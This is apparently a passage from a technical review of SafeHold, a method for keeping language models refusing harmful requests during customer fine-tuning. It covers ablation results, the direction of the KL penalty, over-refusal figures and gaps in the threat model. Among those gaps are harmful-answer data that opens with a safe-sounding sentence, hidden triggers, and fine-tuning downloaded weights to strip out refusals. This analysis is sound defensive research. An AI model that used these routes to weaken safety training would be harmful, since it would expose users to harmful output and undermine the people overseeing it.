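Even at its best weight, the anchor alone left attack success 8.1 to 69.4 percentage points higher than the full method. The largest gap was on Llama-3.2-3B, where attack success was 79.64% with the anchor alone and 10.23% with the full method. No single weight suited every model, and on three of the five models the largest weight gave the worst result.

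The order of the distributions in the KL term may be part of the reason. Reduce the first token to a choice between refusing and complying, and let $p$ be the current probability of complying and $q$ the original one. The slope of the penalty with respect to the log-odds of complying is

$$p(1-p)\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}\right]$$

With $q = 0.02$, the slope is 0.97 when $p$ is 0.5, but only 0.08 when $p$ is 0.99, so the anchor has little effect once compliance is nearly certain. Raising the weight fivefold, from 0.6 to 3.0, does not make up for this twelvefold drop. If the reference model came first in the KL divergence, the slope would be $p - q$, which is 0.97 at $p = 0.99$. The refusal loss also avoids this problem, since its slope on a token stays large while the token is improbable.

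This explanation is untested, and the ablation does not include a KL penalty with the reference model first or one on every token of the refusal. SafeGrad puts the reference model first and does not limit the penalty to the first token. Yi and colleagues found that KL was more effective there than a refusal loss, the reverse of SafeHold's ranking. The two studies also differ in the share of harmful data, the learning rate and SafeGrad's use of gradient projection, so they don't show which order is better. They do show that the weak results for SafeHold's anchor don't necessarily apply to every KL penalty on safety prompts.

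The refusal weight matters just as much. With the anchor on, halving $\lambda_r$ raised average attack success from 23.1% to 48.6% and over-refusal to 13.3%. Doubling it raised attack success to 37.6% and over-refusal to 15.7%. The higher attack success at the doubled weight is surprising, because one would expect a heavier refusal loss to trade more over-refusal for fewer harmful answers.

These swings make the anchor's 20-point contribution less certain. At half the refusal weight, the full method did worse than the refusal loss alone at its normal weight. Tian and colleagues tested the refusal loss alone at only one weight, so a better-tuned version might close some of the gap. The anchor helped on all five models, which is unlikely to be luck, but each comparison comes from a single seed, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

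### Adaptive customers and released weights

SafeHold's threat model lets the customer choose all of the training data, but the tests use ready-made datasets that were not designed to defeat it. In *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning*, ordinary fine-tuning on harmful answers that began with a safe-sounding sentence taught the model to refuse first and then answer. Such data would conflict little with SafeHold's anchor, and might also conflict little with the refusal loss, which does not apply after the provider's two sentences end. Adding an end marker to the target refusal would be an easy partial remedy. The tests also do not include a hidden trigger.

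The experiments are also limited in scope. The largest model tested has 8 billion parameters, every run uses LoRA on compressed weights, and the main results come from one set of 300 harmful examples. A customer with thousands of examples could train for much longer.

Tian and colleagues do not test how long a SafeHold model keeps refusing once someone fine-tunes it without the two terms. Their undefended runs give some idea of the risk, since 600 ordinary updates on 300 examples were enough to bring attack success to 95%. A provider that lets customers download their fine-tuned models should not count on SafeHold to protect those models after download.
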